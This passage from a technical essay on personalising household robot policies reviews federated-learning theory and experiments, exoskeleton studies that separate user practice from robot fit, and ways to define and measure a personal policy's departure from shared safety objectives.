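"Optimal" here ignores constant factors, as Chen and colleagues point out, so a mix can still do better than either simple choice. The cup example with four demonstrations is exactly at the threshold, where the two simple choices tie and the mix halves the error. In the one-setting model, a mix can never reduce the error to less than half that of the better simple choice. With 16 demonstrations, it only lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.20. An owner would certainly notice if a robot failed half as often,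 so a factor that makes no difference to the theorem can matter a lot in practice.

For supervised learning, Chen and colleagues suggest training both ways, comparing the test errors and deploying the better model, which does not require knowing R. On a robot, that comparison takes the hundreds of trials described in the previous section. They also warn that a low average risk does not guarantee a low risk for each client. In a fleet of 20 homes with equal amounts of data, the bound on the average allows one home to have 20 times the average excess risk. Their guarantees for individual clients require the stricter condition that every client's best weights lie within R of the mean.

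In the journal version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), Chen and colleagues find that, under further conditions, FedAvg followed by local fine-tuning is also optimal up to constants. This result is closer to robot practice, since a maker who trains a shared policy across the fleet and then adapts it in each home uses the same procedure.

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*, replace the choice between two methods with a single adjustable one. They train the shared weights and all the personal weights together, with a penalty λ on the distance between them. With a suitable λ, the expected squared error of each client's weights is of order

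1/N + min(R², 1/n),

which matches the lower bound at every level of heterogeneity. The penalty should be large when clients are similar and small when they differ. A small penalty also means less communication with the server. However, the recommended λ depends on R, which nobody knows for a fleet of kitchens, so in practice someone would have to try several values on held-out data.

Both sets of proofs assume a strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A VLA's loss does not have that shape. Two sets of its weights can be far apart and still produce the same behaviour, so the distance between two homes' weights doesn't show how differently their robots should act. However, Yu and colleagues found similar patterns in experiments with convolutional image networks. For robot policies, the theory is mainly useful for choosing what to compare: the shared policy, a policy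 trained only on local data, and something in between.

### Three VLAs on forty simulated tasks

Duan and colleagues call their testbed DECENT-VLA. The simulated part uses LIBERO, a benchmark with 40 manipulation tasks and 1,693 demonstrations. Eight clients each received five tasks that no other client had, with 203 to 225 demonstrations per client. In each round, the clients trained for 250 steps before the server averaged their weights. Besides π0.5 and SmolVLA, the study includes GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA with about 3.1 billion weights.

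For the personal policies, clients shared either the action head or the backbone (the large pretrained part that processes images and language) and kept the other local. The table shows success rates over 400 attempts, except for the pooled π0.5 result, which comes from 50 attempts per task.

| Model | Pooled data, one policy | FedAvg, one policy | Personal action head, shared backbone | Personal backbone, shared action head |
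|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00% | 97.50% | 97.25% | 95.25% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.75% | 91.00% | 71.25% | 86.25% |
| SmolVLA | 90.00% | 75.25% | 85.75% | 81.50% |

Each task belongs to exactly one client, so subtracting the FedAvg score from a personal score gives the average gain per user. SmolVLA gained 10.5 points with personal action heads (95% interval roughly 5 to 16). The best personal version of π0.5 lost 0.25 points, or one attempt in 400. GR00T lost 4.75 points in its better configuration and almost 20 in the other, so no single part of the network was best to keep local.

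Duan and colleagues attribute this to SmolVLA's weaker pretraining, as they do with LoRA. Clients training SmolVLA drift further apart, so averaging their models works poorly, and keeping the action head out of the average avoids part of that damage.

The pooled results support this explanation. A single SmolVLA policy trained on everybody's demonstrations succeeded in 90% of attempts, so the clients' tasks were compatible and no client needed its own policy. FedAvg's success rate was 14.75 points lower, and personal action heads gained back 10.5 of those points. In the cup example, by contrast, the gain comes from users wanting different things, so pooling their demonstrations would not provide it.

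Duan and colleagues also tried two alternatives to FedAvg for training the shared π0.5 policy. FedProx, which penalises clients for moving away from the weights the server sent them, scored 94.25%, and FedAdam, which changes how the server applies the combined update, scored 96.25%. They argue that the FedProx penalty kept clients from reaching their best weights, which were far from the shared ones. That is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that π0.5 averages well because it needs only small changes. The penalty may instead have slowed training, which was limited to 100 rounds. They tested only one penalty strength, and their FedProx runs still produced one policy for everybody, so the result isn't evidence against the adjustable personal models that Yu and colleagues analysed.

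Averaging did beat pooling when objects swapped positions at test time, with the federated π0.5 policy succeeding in 43.25% of attempts and the pooled one in 22.50%. Duan and colleagues suggest that each client memorises where things are in its own tasks, and that averaging cancels out what the clients do not have in common. If that is right, a personal policy could bring the memorisation back, because its local part is never averaged. Duan and colleagues did not test personal policies on the swapped layouts. The possibility matters for home robots because people move shoes and cups around, though they rarely move cabinets.

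### The missing baseline

Duan and colleagues say that each site currently fine-tunes a released model in isolation, but they report no results for a policy trained that way. They compare federated policies with pooled training, which they assume privacy would prevent, and personal policies with the federated ones. In the theory's terms, they tested the shared policy and a mixture but not local training, which might have beaten both.

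The missing local-only baseline matters because of how they divided the tasks. Each client has about 42 demonstrations for each of its tasks, the same number per task as the pooled policy. On its own tasks, a client that trains alone therefore loses only what it could have learned from other people's tasks. If SmolVLA, trained alone, reached 80%, sharing the backbone would have added 5.75 points. If it reached 90%, sharing would have subtracted 4.25 points, and these clients would do better to leave the federation. The published numbers are compatible with either result. Ye and colleagues' policies for two scanned rooms did beat a local-only baseline, though with more training data.

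The loss for GR00T has more than one possible cause. In the fully shared run, the clients trained only the action head and left the backbone frozen, as NVIDIA's published recipe recommends. In the personal runs, every client trained both. A backbone of about 1.5 billion weights, adapted to 200 or so demonstrations, could easily get worse whether or not the rest of the model is shared. Separating the two effects would have required a fully shared run with a trainable backbone, or a personal run with a frozen one.

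Training length may also have affected the results. The personal runs were limited to 100 rounds, while the scores for the fully shared policies are the best over all the rounds evaluated. The fully shared GR00T policy scored 85.75% after 80 rounds, about the same as the best personal result. If it reached 91.00% only after round 100, the personal version may have needed more rounds too.

GR00T's drop was also uneven across clients. Its average fell 4.75 points, from 91.00% to 86.25%, which amounts to 19 fewer successful attempts. Duan and colleagues report that the drop is concentrated in two tasks of a single client, which have 20 attempts between them. If those tasks account for nearly all of the drop, that client's success rate fell by up to 38 points and the other seven clients were hardly affected.

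### Two and three real sites

On the SO-101 arms, averaging was clearly worse than pooling. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on six cube-stacking tasks with 50 demonstrations each. With two sites, the pooled policy succeeded in 70.8% of 120 trials and the federated policy in 55.0%, a gap of 15.8 points. In a separate experiment with three sites, whose wrist angles differed greatly, the gap was 24.5 points over 180 trials. The margins of error are about 12 and 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either gap.

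The federated policy usually reached for the correct cube but failed to grip it firmly or place it precisely. Duan and colleagues also ran the three-site policies in a simulated copy of one site. On cube layouts from the training data, the pooled policy completed 13.6% of stacks and the federated policy 7.8%. Both scores are far below those on the real arms, so the simulation supports the ranking of the two policies but doesn't predict their real success rates.

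The pooled result suggests that the sites don't need separate policies. One set of weights reached 67.8% success across all three sites, presumably because the camera images or joint readings show which arm the policy is controlling. In the convex theory, FedAvg and pooled training have the same objective, so differences between clients hurt both equally. On the arms, however, FedAvg scored 24.5 points lower than pooled training with the same demonstrations. That loss came from training separately and averaging, not from using one policy for three sites.

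Nobody has tested a personal policy or a single-site policy on these arms. A personal action head might well help when wrists are calibrated this differently, because it would not share output weights with an arm that uses other angles. That is a guess based on a simulation in which all the clients used identical robots.

### Six hoppers with rearranged joints

*Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2026) includes the local-only baseline that DECENT-VLA lacks. The study used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three joints that earns reward mainly by moving forward. Each of six clients had an "action map", which reorders the policy's three joint commands and multiplies them by a fixed factor before they reach the simulator. The same output could therefore bend a different joint, with a different force, for each client, which is an extreme version of the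 miscalibrated wrist.

All the clients learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, under three arrangements. In Single PPO, each client trained alone. In FedAvg PPO, the server periodically averaged all the weights. In FedPer PPO, it averaged only the lower layers, called the trunk, and each client kept its own output layers. Wang and colleagues compared the returns (total reward per episode) after 400,000 simulation steps per client. The last column of the table is the ratio of the other two.

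| Action maps | FedPer relative to training alone | FedPer relative to FedAvg | FedAvg relative to training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two maps, three clients each | 2.04 times | 1.40 times | 1.46 times |
| Six different maps | 2.63 times | 3.78 times | 0.70 times |

Full averaging was almost 50% better than training alone with two maps, but 30% worse with six. Chen and colleagues derive this kind of reversal for convex models, where sharing everything goes from better to worse than sharing nothing as heterogeneity increases. The mixed arrangement was best in both cases. Its lead over FedAvg rose from 1.40 to 3.78 times, but much of that increase came from FedAvg's collapse. Its lead over training alone, the baseline a client would care about if it could leave the fleet, rose from 2.04 to 2.63 times.

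These ratios come from three random seeds. They were measured early in training, so they mostly reflect how fast the clients learn, and a client working alone might catch up with much longer training. The clients also differed in the order and scale of their commands, which suits the method because a separate output layer can correct exactly those differences. If one owner wanted the robot to hop and another wanted it to stand still, the same split might work less well.

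The trunk was also useful to a new client. Wang and colleagues took it from the run with six maps, attached new output layers and trained only those, which contain 1,031 of the network's 69,895 weights. On the ordinary Hopper, the return after 400,000 steps was 1,328, compared with 245 for a network trained from scratch. With commands scaled down to half strength, outside the training range, it was 701 compared with 200. Training the whole network from the same starting point was less effective in both tests. The tests are easier than they sound, because one of the original clients had already trained with the normal joint order, which is among the six reorderings.

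This result suggests that the server's model in DECENT-VLA may still be a good starting point for a new home that trains its own output layers. The model scored 0% because a shared part with no matching output layers cannot control a robot. Duan and colleagues did not report testing it as a starting point.

Much of the Hopper paper is a mathematical analysis of a related algorithm, pFedAC. It is an actor-critic method, in which a second model, the critic, helps the policy learn by predicting future reward. The clients share a linear representation for their critics and keep their policies separate. With K clients and T rounds, Wang and colleagues prove that the average critic error and the policy gradient shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√(TK), so additional clients speed up learning even when their surroundings differ. A small gradient means that minor changes would no longer improve a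 policy, but the policy may still be poor. The proof also doesn't cover FedPer PPO, in which the policies share neural network layers as well.

### Navigation in simulated houses

Homes differ in more natural ways in *pFedNavi* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a navigation study that treated each simulated house as a client. A software agent had to follow written directions through the rooms and stop within 3 metres of the goal. The houses differed in size and layout, and the people who wrote the directions used different words and amounts of detail.

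The method chooses which layers to personalise for each house in each round. For every layer in the part of the network that selects movements, the client learns a number between 0 and 1, like w in the cup example, that sets how the shared weights are mixed with the client's own earlier weights. If the number reaches 0.6, the layer counts as personal, and the client then learns a finer mix for the layer's individual weights. One layer that connects language to movement is always personal, and the layers that process the wording of the directions stay shared.

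With ResNet image features, personalisation raised success on the R2R benchmark from 50.7% with FedAvg to 54.5%, a gain of 3.8 percentage points (the 7.5% improvement that Yang and colleagues report is relative). With CLIP features, the shared policy started higher, at 59.5%, and personalisation added only 1.2 points. As with SmolVLA and π0.5, the weaker shared model gained more. On the larger RxR benchmark, success barely changed, from 39.9% to 40.1%, although the agents took more efficient routes.

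The scores for the two methods are not quite comparable. Yang and colleagues averaged the individual clients' results for the personal policies but used a single overall score for the shared policy. If the average weights every house equally and the overall score weights every route equally, a few small, easy houses could produce a difference of a point or two without any real gain. The study also includes no agents trained on one house alone. The personalised method reached a chosen training loss in 208 rounds instead of 288, but each round took 3.6 minutes instead of 2.2. If those times apply to the same runs, it took about 18% longer in total to reach that loss.

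Personalising every layer lowered success on RxR to 32.7%, 7.2 points below the fully shared policy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to each house having too little data to learn both general navigation and the peculiarities of one building. The cup example has the same problem when w is too high. With a single demonstration, a robot that relies entirely on local data has an error of 4, compared with 1 for the shared setting. However, the fully personalised navigation agents stopped slightly closer to the goal on average, 8.52 metres away compared with 8.62, so whether they did worse depends partly on whether the owner cares about reaching the goal or getting near it.

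## Telling the robot's improvement from the user's own learning

The hoppers and navigation agents in the previous section had no owners, but when a person works with a robot, the score J_k also depends on what that person does, and people get better with practice. Over a month, the owner of a kitchen robot may learn to pull the dishwasher rack all the way out, leave space between the cups and word instructions in a way the robot handles well. If the robot trains on the owner's data during the same month, the change in J_k from the first week to the last will include the effect of everything the owner has learned, so it can't all be attributed to the personal policy.

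Powered exoskeletons, which are robots that people wear, show how large this error can be. Some are worn on the lower leg, where a motor helps the ankle push off at each step. Researchers can calculate how much energy the wearer spends on walking from the oxygen and carbon dioxide in their breath. The controller is much simpler than a VLA. In the ankle studies below, four numbers describe the whole pattern of assistance: the peak torque (turning force), when it occurs, how long the torque takes to rise, and how long it takes to fall.

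### Three parts of a benefit

Let V(π, h) be the user's score with policy π at practice level h, where h is 0 for a beginner and 1 after training, and let V_0 be the score without any help from the robot. The full benefit of a personal policy to a practised user is then the sum of three parts:

V(π_k, 1) − V_0 = [V(π_G, 0) − V_0] + [V(π_G, 1) − V(π_G, 0)] + [V(π_k, 1) − V(π_G, 1)].

The first bracket is generic assistance, or what the shared policy does for a beginner. The second is the user's practice. The third is the fit to this user, which is the per-user gain with the level of practice held constant.

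Suppose the score is the share of dishwasher loads that the robot finishes without the owner stepping in, so V_0 is zero. With invented numbers, the four combinations of policy and practice might look like this:

| | Shared policy | Personal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Owner without practice | 50% | 55% |
| Owner after four weeks | 68% | 80% |

The owner sees a rise from 50% to 80%. If practice is counted first, it accounts for 18 of those 30 points and the fit of the personal policy accounts for 12. But for someone without practice, switching to the personal policy adds only 5 points, and practice then adds the other 25. The two figures for fit differ by 7 points because this personal policy helps a practised owner more than a beginner, so a study has to state which level of practice its figure refers to. For an owner who plans to keep the robot, the relevant figure is the 12-point gain with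 practice.

### How much of the benefit was practice

In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) measured three of these four combinations. They recruited sixteen healthy young adults who had never worn an exoskeleton and randomly assigned them to three groups. One dropped out, leaving five in each group. On the first day, everyone walked on a treadmill with a generic torque pattern, the average of patterns tuned for ten other people in a pilot experiment. On each of the following training days (five for most people), they walked for 72 minutes and then took the same tests again.

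For one group, the device tuned itself to the wearer throughout the training. Zhang and colleagues described this method, human-in-the-loop optimisation, in *Science* in 2017. The wearer tries a series of torque patterns for two minutes each, and a computer ranks them by estimated energy use, then generates new patterns close to the best ones. For a second group, the tuning restarted from the same point every day. The third group practised only with the generic pattern.

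The table gives the energy saved after training, compared with wearing the exoskeleton while it applied no torque. On the first day, the generic pattern saved an average of 10.0% across all fifteen people.

| Group | Generic pattern | Own tuned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning continued from day to day | 30.6% | 39.6% |
| Tuning restarted every day | 17.5% | 11.6% |
| Practice with the generic pattern only | 28.2% | none |

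In the first group, the 39.6% saving consists of 10.0 points from generic assistance, 20.6 from practice and 9.0 from fit. A before-and-after comparison would have put the tuning's contribution at 29.6 points, more than three times the actual figure, because it would have included the gain from practice.

The split is approximate, because the 10.0% is an average over fifteen people and the other two figures come from five of them. The share due to practice may be even larger, because the first day's baseline was probably too high, exaggerating the early saving. People needed about 27 minutes to get used to walking in the device with no torque. In the group that practised only with the generic pattern, the improvement since the first day was not statistically significant, partly because some members had already saved a lot of energy that day.

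Learning also took longer than most exoskeleton studies last. Poggensee and Collins fitted the curve a + a₀e^(−ωt) to the energy people used when walking with the generic pattern, where t is the time spent walking with assistance and a is the level at which the wearer's energy use eventually settles. Across all the groups, energy use took 109 minutes to come within 5% of that level. It took 131 minutes in the group with continued tuning and 218 in the group that practised only with the generic pattern, so some variation early in training seems to help people learn.

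Too much variation may do the opposite. The group whose tuning restarted every day saved less energy with the generic pattern than the other two groups did, and its members saved even less with their own tuned patterns than with the generic one. Each tuned pattern came from a single 72-minute session that started with the torque peaking at 45% of the stride, whereas the best patterns in the first group peaked at about 54%. Poggensee and Collins do not assume that these one-day patterns were best for their wearers.

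### A fairer generic pattern

The 9.0 points attributed to fit might not all come from differences between people. The generic pattern was based on people with only two days of experience. Its peak torque was 0.54 newton metres per kilogram of body weight, compared with an average of 0.68 for the tuned patterns. Practised wearers can tolerate and use stronger assistance, so a stronger generic pattern might have captured part of the gain. The best timing of the peak varied between people by less than 2% of the stride.

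Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in a laboratory experiment in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*. Their nine participants each had at least eight hours' experience with powered ankle exoskeletons, and the generic pattern was the average of the patterns that Poggensee and Collins had tuned for trained wearers. Participants used significantly less energy, on average, with their own patterns than with the generic one. A better average cannot explain the difference, because the nine participants' patterns averaged out to about the same values as the generic pattern. However, the participants had spent more than two and a half hours the day before walking with patterns close to their own best one, so recent practice could still explain some of the difference.

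Slade and colleagues also made the tuning faster. They trained a model on about 3,600 combinations of wearer and torque pattern from earlier tests to predict from ankle motion which of two patterns lets the wearer use less energy. The device then needed 30 seconds per pattern instead of two minutes, and no breathing mask. Tuning took 32 minutes, compared with 128 for the older method, and the results were about equally good.

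This made it possible to tune outdoors. Ten experienced users walked along a public path for an hour, in short stretches at different speeds, while a portable exoskeleton adjusted itself. The next day, they walked 9% faster with their tuned assistance than in normal shoes and used 17% less energy per distance. That was roughly twice the benefit of a generic controller that adjusted only to walking speed. But the generic controller's settings came from treadmill tests, and people preferred stronger torque outdoors. Slade and colleagues acknowledge that a generic controller using the average of the outdoor settings might have done better.

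The third bracket in the formula can therefore include a fit to the place as well as to the person. For example, a kitchen robot that has learned where glare falls on the worktop is more useful to its owner, but what it has learned would be equally useful to the next tenant. Separating the two effects would require a generic policy that comes from other people in the same surroundings.

### Large benefits without tuning

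The size of the generic part depends on how good the generic policy is. In *Improving Walking Economy With an Ankle Exoskeleton Prior to Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, one fixed ankle pattern saved 17.1% compared with no torque, before any tuning. The paper recommends that pattern from among several, so the figure may be somewhat inflated, as with the best of ten checkpoints.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, trained a controller for a hip exoskeleton entirely on a simulated body with 208 muscles, using ten seconds of recorded motion per activity from one person. Training took eight hours on a single graphics card. Eight people then wore the real device, with no tuning of the controller to any of them. They used 24.3% less energy for walking, 13.1% less for running and 15.4% less for climbing stairs than without an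 exoskeleton.

This saving is larger than the 16% achieved by the personally tuned ankle device of Slade and colleagues, compared with normal shoes at the same treadmill speed of 1.25 metres per second. But the two devices assist different joints and were tested on different people, so the comparison doesn't show how much tuning helps. Luo and colleagues tested their device switched on, switched off and not worn at all. They would have needed a fourth condition, with a personally tuned version of the same controller, to find out whether tuning added anything.

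Their controller does respond to individuals. It reads the angle and speed of each thigh 100 times a second, and its torque pattern differed slightly between wearers. A single shared policy can work well here because the sensors supply the information about who is wearing the device. *Diff-MomentFormer* describes a related controller that estimates the forces at the wearer's joints from sensor data and so needs less manual tuning.

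Collins, De Groote and other exoskeleton researchers dispute the result in *Experiment-free learning of exoskeleton assistance remains an unsolved problem*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They treat the savings as still unconfirmed. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Collins and Slade, two of the preprint's ten authors, developed the tuning methods described above, and Luo and co-author Hao Su are co-inventors on intellectual property related to the simulated controller.

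Even if the savings hold up, fit could still bring a real benefit. The wearers in all three studies were able-bodied, and one controller may suit nearly everybody in such a group. Poggensee and Collins suggest that for similar users, the extra energy savings may not justify the tuning time, whereas a more varied population may need some tuning to benefit at all. The cup example in the previous section points to the same conclusion, since local data help more when users differ more. Luo and colleagues state that their controller is not directly suitable for people with gait impairments.

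### A design that separates the parts

Users need to be fully trained before the comparison starts, and the amount of training depends on the device. In *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit assisting the hip joint*, the reduction in metabolic energy use grew from 6.2% in the first session to 10.5% in the third and then stopped growing, so two sessions of 20 minutes seem to have been enough. Five months after the last session, it was still 10.1%. A break between two conditions therefore does not remove the effect of practice in the way that a break in a drug trial lets the first treatment wear off.

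The order of the policies therefore has to vary between users. In a crossover design, each user tries both policies, and half start with the personal one. Suppose the personal policy is better by f, and users improve by q between the first test and the second. The personal policy will then appear better by f + q among users who try it second, and by f − q among those who try it first. The average of these two differences is f, as long as both halves improve by the same amount.

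*The impact of gait pattern personalization on the perception of rigid robotic guidance* is a pilot study in which healthy participants walked in an exoskeleton that guided their hips, knees and pelvis along personalised, standard and random gait patterns. The personalised pattern came from a statistical model based on body measurements, demographic data and walking speed. Participants' ratings differed very little between the three patterns, but they generally found the last pattern they tried more comfortable and natural than the first, regardless of which patterns these were. If everyone had tried the personalised pattern last, it would probably have received the best ratings.

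Poggensee and Collins also balanced the order within each person by running four conditions in the sequence ABCDDCBA. Every condition had the same average position, so a steady improvement would add equally to all of them. Early learning isn't steady, though. Suppose two identical policies are tested in the order ABBA, and practice adds 0, 4, 6 and 7 points to the scores on the four trials. Policy A then gains an average of 3.5 points and policy B gains 5, so B seems better by 1.5 points, which is another reason to train people before comparing policies.

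After training, the user should return to the shared policy for a while without knowing it, because expectations can affect both how people use a robot and how they rate it. Poggensee and Collins played a sound to announce each new torque pattern. They also played it every two minutes for the group that practised only with the generic pattern, although nothing changed.

Switching users back to the shared policy can still exaggerate the gain from fitting the robot to them. After weeks with a personal policy, a user's habits may suit it so well that the shared policy works worse for them than for someone who had never left it. Comparison with a separate group that practises only with the shared policy reveals this. In the exoskeleton study, that group saved 28.2% with the generic pattern and the people with continued tuning saved 30.6% with it, so there was no sign of this effect. The gain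 from tuning was 9.0 points when measured against the same people using the generic pattern, and 11.4 points when measured against the separate group. With five people per group and the reported spread between them, the 95% interval for the 11.4-point gain runs from about 1 to 21 points.

### From exoskeletons to kitchens

The same design works for household robots, but the percentages do not apply to them. An exoskeleton moves with its wearer, so the wearer's skill affects the result at every step. A kitchen robot may work while its owner is out, in which case the owner's practice matters only through preparation, such as clearing the counter and wording the instruction well. So practice may well account for a smaller share of the benefit.

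The owner's practice can also improve the robot's policy. A person who teaches a Flourish 1 by moving a phone will probably guide the arm more smoothly in the tenth chore than in the first, and smoother demonstrations produce a better personal policy. A test that returns the robot to the shared policy counts this improvement as fit. That is reasonable for the owner, because the robot keeps the better policy. A maker who wants to know whether a new training method works should train policies with both the old and new methods on the same demonstrations.

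Blinding is harder at home because an owner can see which way up the cups are, whereas the wearer of an exoskeleton may not notice a small change in torque. The owner could instead score photographs of the finished shelf without being told which policy arranged it, which would at least remove the influence of having watched the robot. Energy use can also be measured the same way for every wearer, but each owner judges the shelf by a personal standard, which may change as they live with the robot.

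The beginner's score is the hardest part to measure. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% takes about 200 attempts with each policy, and after 200 dishwasher loads the user is no longer a beginner. A maker can estimate the beginner's score by combining the first few loads of many new owners. A single owner can compare the two policies only after the learning has levelled off, which measures the fit but leaves the other two parts unknown.

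## What the shared objective is and how to measure departure from it

We can't learn anything about the standard for the whole fleet from one user's gain, even if we measure that gain accurately. In the knife example, J_G was a single safety rule. But "global objective" can mean at least four things, and a personal policy may score well on one and badly on another.

### Four meanings of "global objective"

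One possible shared objective is FedAvg's weighted average of the users' scores, Σ_k p_k J_k(π), which assumes that every home runs the same policy. If each home runs its own, the average becomes Σ_k p_k J_k(π_k), and the two averages can move in opposite directions. Suppose home A has half the weight, homes B and C have a quarter each, and the owner of home A is left-handed. The shared policy hands cups to people's right hands, so it scores 0.60 in home A and 0.90 in the other two, for an average of 0.75. A policy adapted to home A scores 0.90 there but would score 0.50 in B and C. The second average rises to 0.90 if only home A runs the adapted policy, while the first falls to 0.70 because it assumes all three homes run it.

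Another possible standard is how well one policy performs every task that any user in the fleet needs. Duan and colleagues tested their fully shared policies this way on all 40 tasks of their eight clients. By this standard, a robot that forgets how to wipe a table has got worse, even if its owner always wipes the table by hand.

Every robot must follow certain rules, such as not hurting bystanders and obeying the law, and these can't be traded off between homes. Gentle handling in 19 kitchens does not make up for an injury in the twentieth. The rules also protect people who are not users and so have no score in the average. A suitable measure is the probability that a robot breaks a rule in a given period, which should be low in every home, not only on average.

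The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements of this kind for machinery. It also defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change, made after the sale, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk enough that the machine needs new guards tied into its safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. A maker that sells a robot for owners to train has foreseen the training, so ordinary personalisation would probably not count. The regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, but it isn't clear whether this exclusion covers a kitchen robot. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories of product that need a third-party assessment, including safety components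 whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A learned function that stops the arm near a person might belong in that category, but a learned skill such as loading a dishwasher probably would not.

A developer's specification sets out how its robot should behave. It can include safety rules, which chores the robot refuses and what it does when an instruction is unclear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a safety framework with semantic, physical and operational layers, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. Local training may affect some safeguards and not others. A speed limit in the arm's motor controller stays in force whatever the policy learns, but recognising that a child is reaching for a knife may well depend on the network that local training changes.

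### A left-handed owner, a fast knife and a visiting child

Three cases show how much judgments based on the four standards can differ. In each, the robot has trained on its owner's data, and the owner is satisfied with the result.

| Standard | Left-handed owner | Owner who wants knives handed over faster | Visiting child who reaches for a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of users' scores | Rises if the policy stays in this home, falls if everyone installs it | Rises, unless other users of the policy dislike the speed | Unchanged, because the child is not a user |
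| Success on all users' tasks | Falls if the robot can no longer hand things to the right | Falls if the robot now drops things when it hurries | Unchanged, because no user has set this task |
| Rules for every robot | Kept | At risk for anyone within reach of the blade | Broken if the robot hands over the knife |
| Developer's specification | Kept, if it allows either hand | Depends on the maker's speed limit | Depends on whether the maker thought of children |

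A robot can save time with the knife by fetching it earlier or by moving it faster. Both please the owner, but only the faster movement increases the force if the blade touches someone. The owner may accept that risk for themselves, but can't accept it on behalf of a partner who is reaching into the same drawer.

The child's visit shows why an average over users cannot replace a rule. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson use a robot that hands a knife to a toddler as an example of harm that follows the robot's immediate action. They argue that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. A robot could hand over the knife slowly, handle first and well within every force limit, and the child could still get hurt a few seconds later.

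### Wanted and unwanted departures

A robot that learns to hand cups to the left has departed from the shared policy, but personalisation is meant to produce such changes. Calling every departure a loss of alignment treats the shared policy as the standard for correct behaviour, and it may be a poor standard. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about language models. In one dataset of human feedback, five contractors supplied half the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. The paper describes the result as implicit personalisation to a small group that nobody chose to represent the users. A shared robot policy can have the same fault if most of its demonstrations come from a few right-handed operators.

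Their alternative is to allow personalisation within limits. In the later version of the proposal, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), the law sets the outermost limits, each organisation sets its own within those, and users may freely adapt whatever remains. A choice at a lower level cannot override a limit at a higher one. Kirk and colleagues mention several philosophical grounds for such limits, including John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would permit personalisation as long as it harms nobody else.

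For a kitchen robot, the choice of hand is up to the owner. The owner can also choose how fast the robot moves a knife, but only below the maker's limit, which must comply with the law. The robot must never give a knife to a toddler, whatever its owner prefers. The scheme gives a robot's owner less freedom than it gives a chatbot's user. Kirk and colleagues' examples of what users might freely change include the style and reading level of answers, because these create few risks for others. A robot's "style" includes how fast it moves and how close it comes to people, and both can cause injuries.

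The scheme also leaves two problems open. First, it sorts what users ask for, but training can also have side effects that nobody requested. If the owner of home A demonstrates left-handed handovers and the robot then starts dropping plates, no limit on requests would have prevented it. Second, an organisation's limits may not serve the public interest. Kirk and colleagues note that they may reflect strategic priorities or profit motives as well as business ethics. If a maker's specification required the robot to recommend the maker's own detergent, an owner who trained that habit away would depart from the specification without harming anyone.

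It is therefore reasonable to call a departure "misalignment" only if it breaks a binding rule, puts people at risk without their agreement, or deprives the owner of something the owner still wants. A breach of any other limit the maker sets is a dispute between the maker and the owner, and researchers who count such breaches should name the limit.

### Three measures of departure

The easiest measure to calculate is the distance between the weights, ‖θ_k − θ_G‖, which doesn't require running the robot, but this distance has no fixed relation to behaviour. For example, a network might multiply its input x by u, replace negative results with zero and multiply the rest by v. It gives the same output for every x with u = 1 and v = 1 as with u = 10 and v = 0.1, although the two sets of weights are about 9 apart. Conversely, if a gripper opens when one number in the network exceeds 0.50, and that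 number is usually 0.49 while the robot carries a cup, raising a single weight by 0.02 could make the robot drop the cup.

The difference in action probabilities is closer to behaviour. For a policy that chooses between separate actions a in a situation s, the total variation distance is

TV(s) = ½ Σ_a |π_k(a|s) − π_G(a|s)|.

The total variation distance between the shared policy π_G and a personal policy π_k in a given situation is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they have no actions in common. If the shared policy puts a knife point down 98% of the time and the personal policy does so 10% of the time, the distance is 0.88. Many studies instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_a π_G(a|s) log[π_G(a|s)/π_k(a|s)]. It has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the personal policy never takes an action that the shared policy sometimes takes.

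Both quantities need to be used carefully on a robot that outputs exact joint positions. If two policies each output a single position, their total variation distance is 1 whenever the positions differ, even by a thousandth of a degree. An evaluator can instead compare the planned movements in centimetres or degrees, but the probability formulas then no longer apply.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested how well a change in action probabilities predicts a loss of other skills. The first test used a small image network, pretrained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing and then trained further on digits alone. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much worse the network became at clothing. In language models with about 3 billion weights, it explained 71% of the variation in the loss. The size of the weight change did not predict the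 loss consistently. KL divergence is attractive for personal robots because it uses only data from the new task, which the owner's robot already has.

Shenfeld and colleagues also made training labels for the digits that allowed perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence. The network trained on those labels lost less than any other, which suggests that the divergence is more than a by-product. Neither percentage comes from a robot, though the study also includes a simulated arm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship in language models, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks. In its comparison of two kinds of supervised training, a larger divergence did not always mean a larger drop.

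The third measure is the loss of J_G, J_G(π_G) − J_G(π_k). Only this measure can distinguish the case of the left-handed owner from that of the visiting child. A policy that switches hands may differ from the shared policy in almost every handover without breaking a rule, while a policy that gives knives to children may differ in only one moment a year. Measuring J_G directly takes many trials when the harm is rare. To show with 95% confidence that a robot breaks a rule in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a violation. The attempts must also include situations in which the rule matters, since 3,000 handovers to adults would not test whether the robot gives knives to children.

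### What a small change in actions can do

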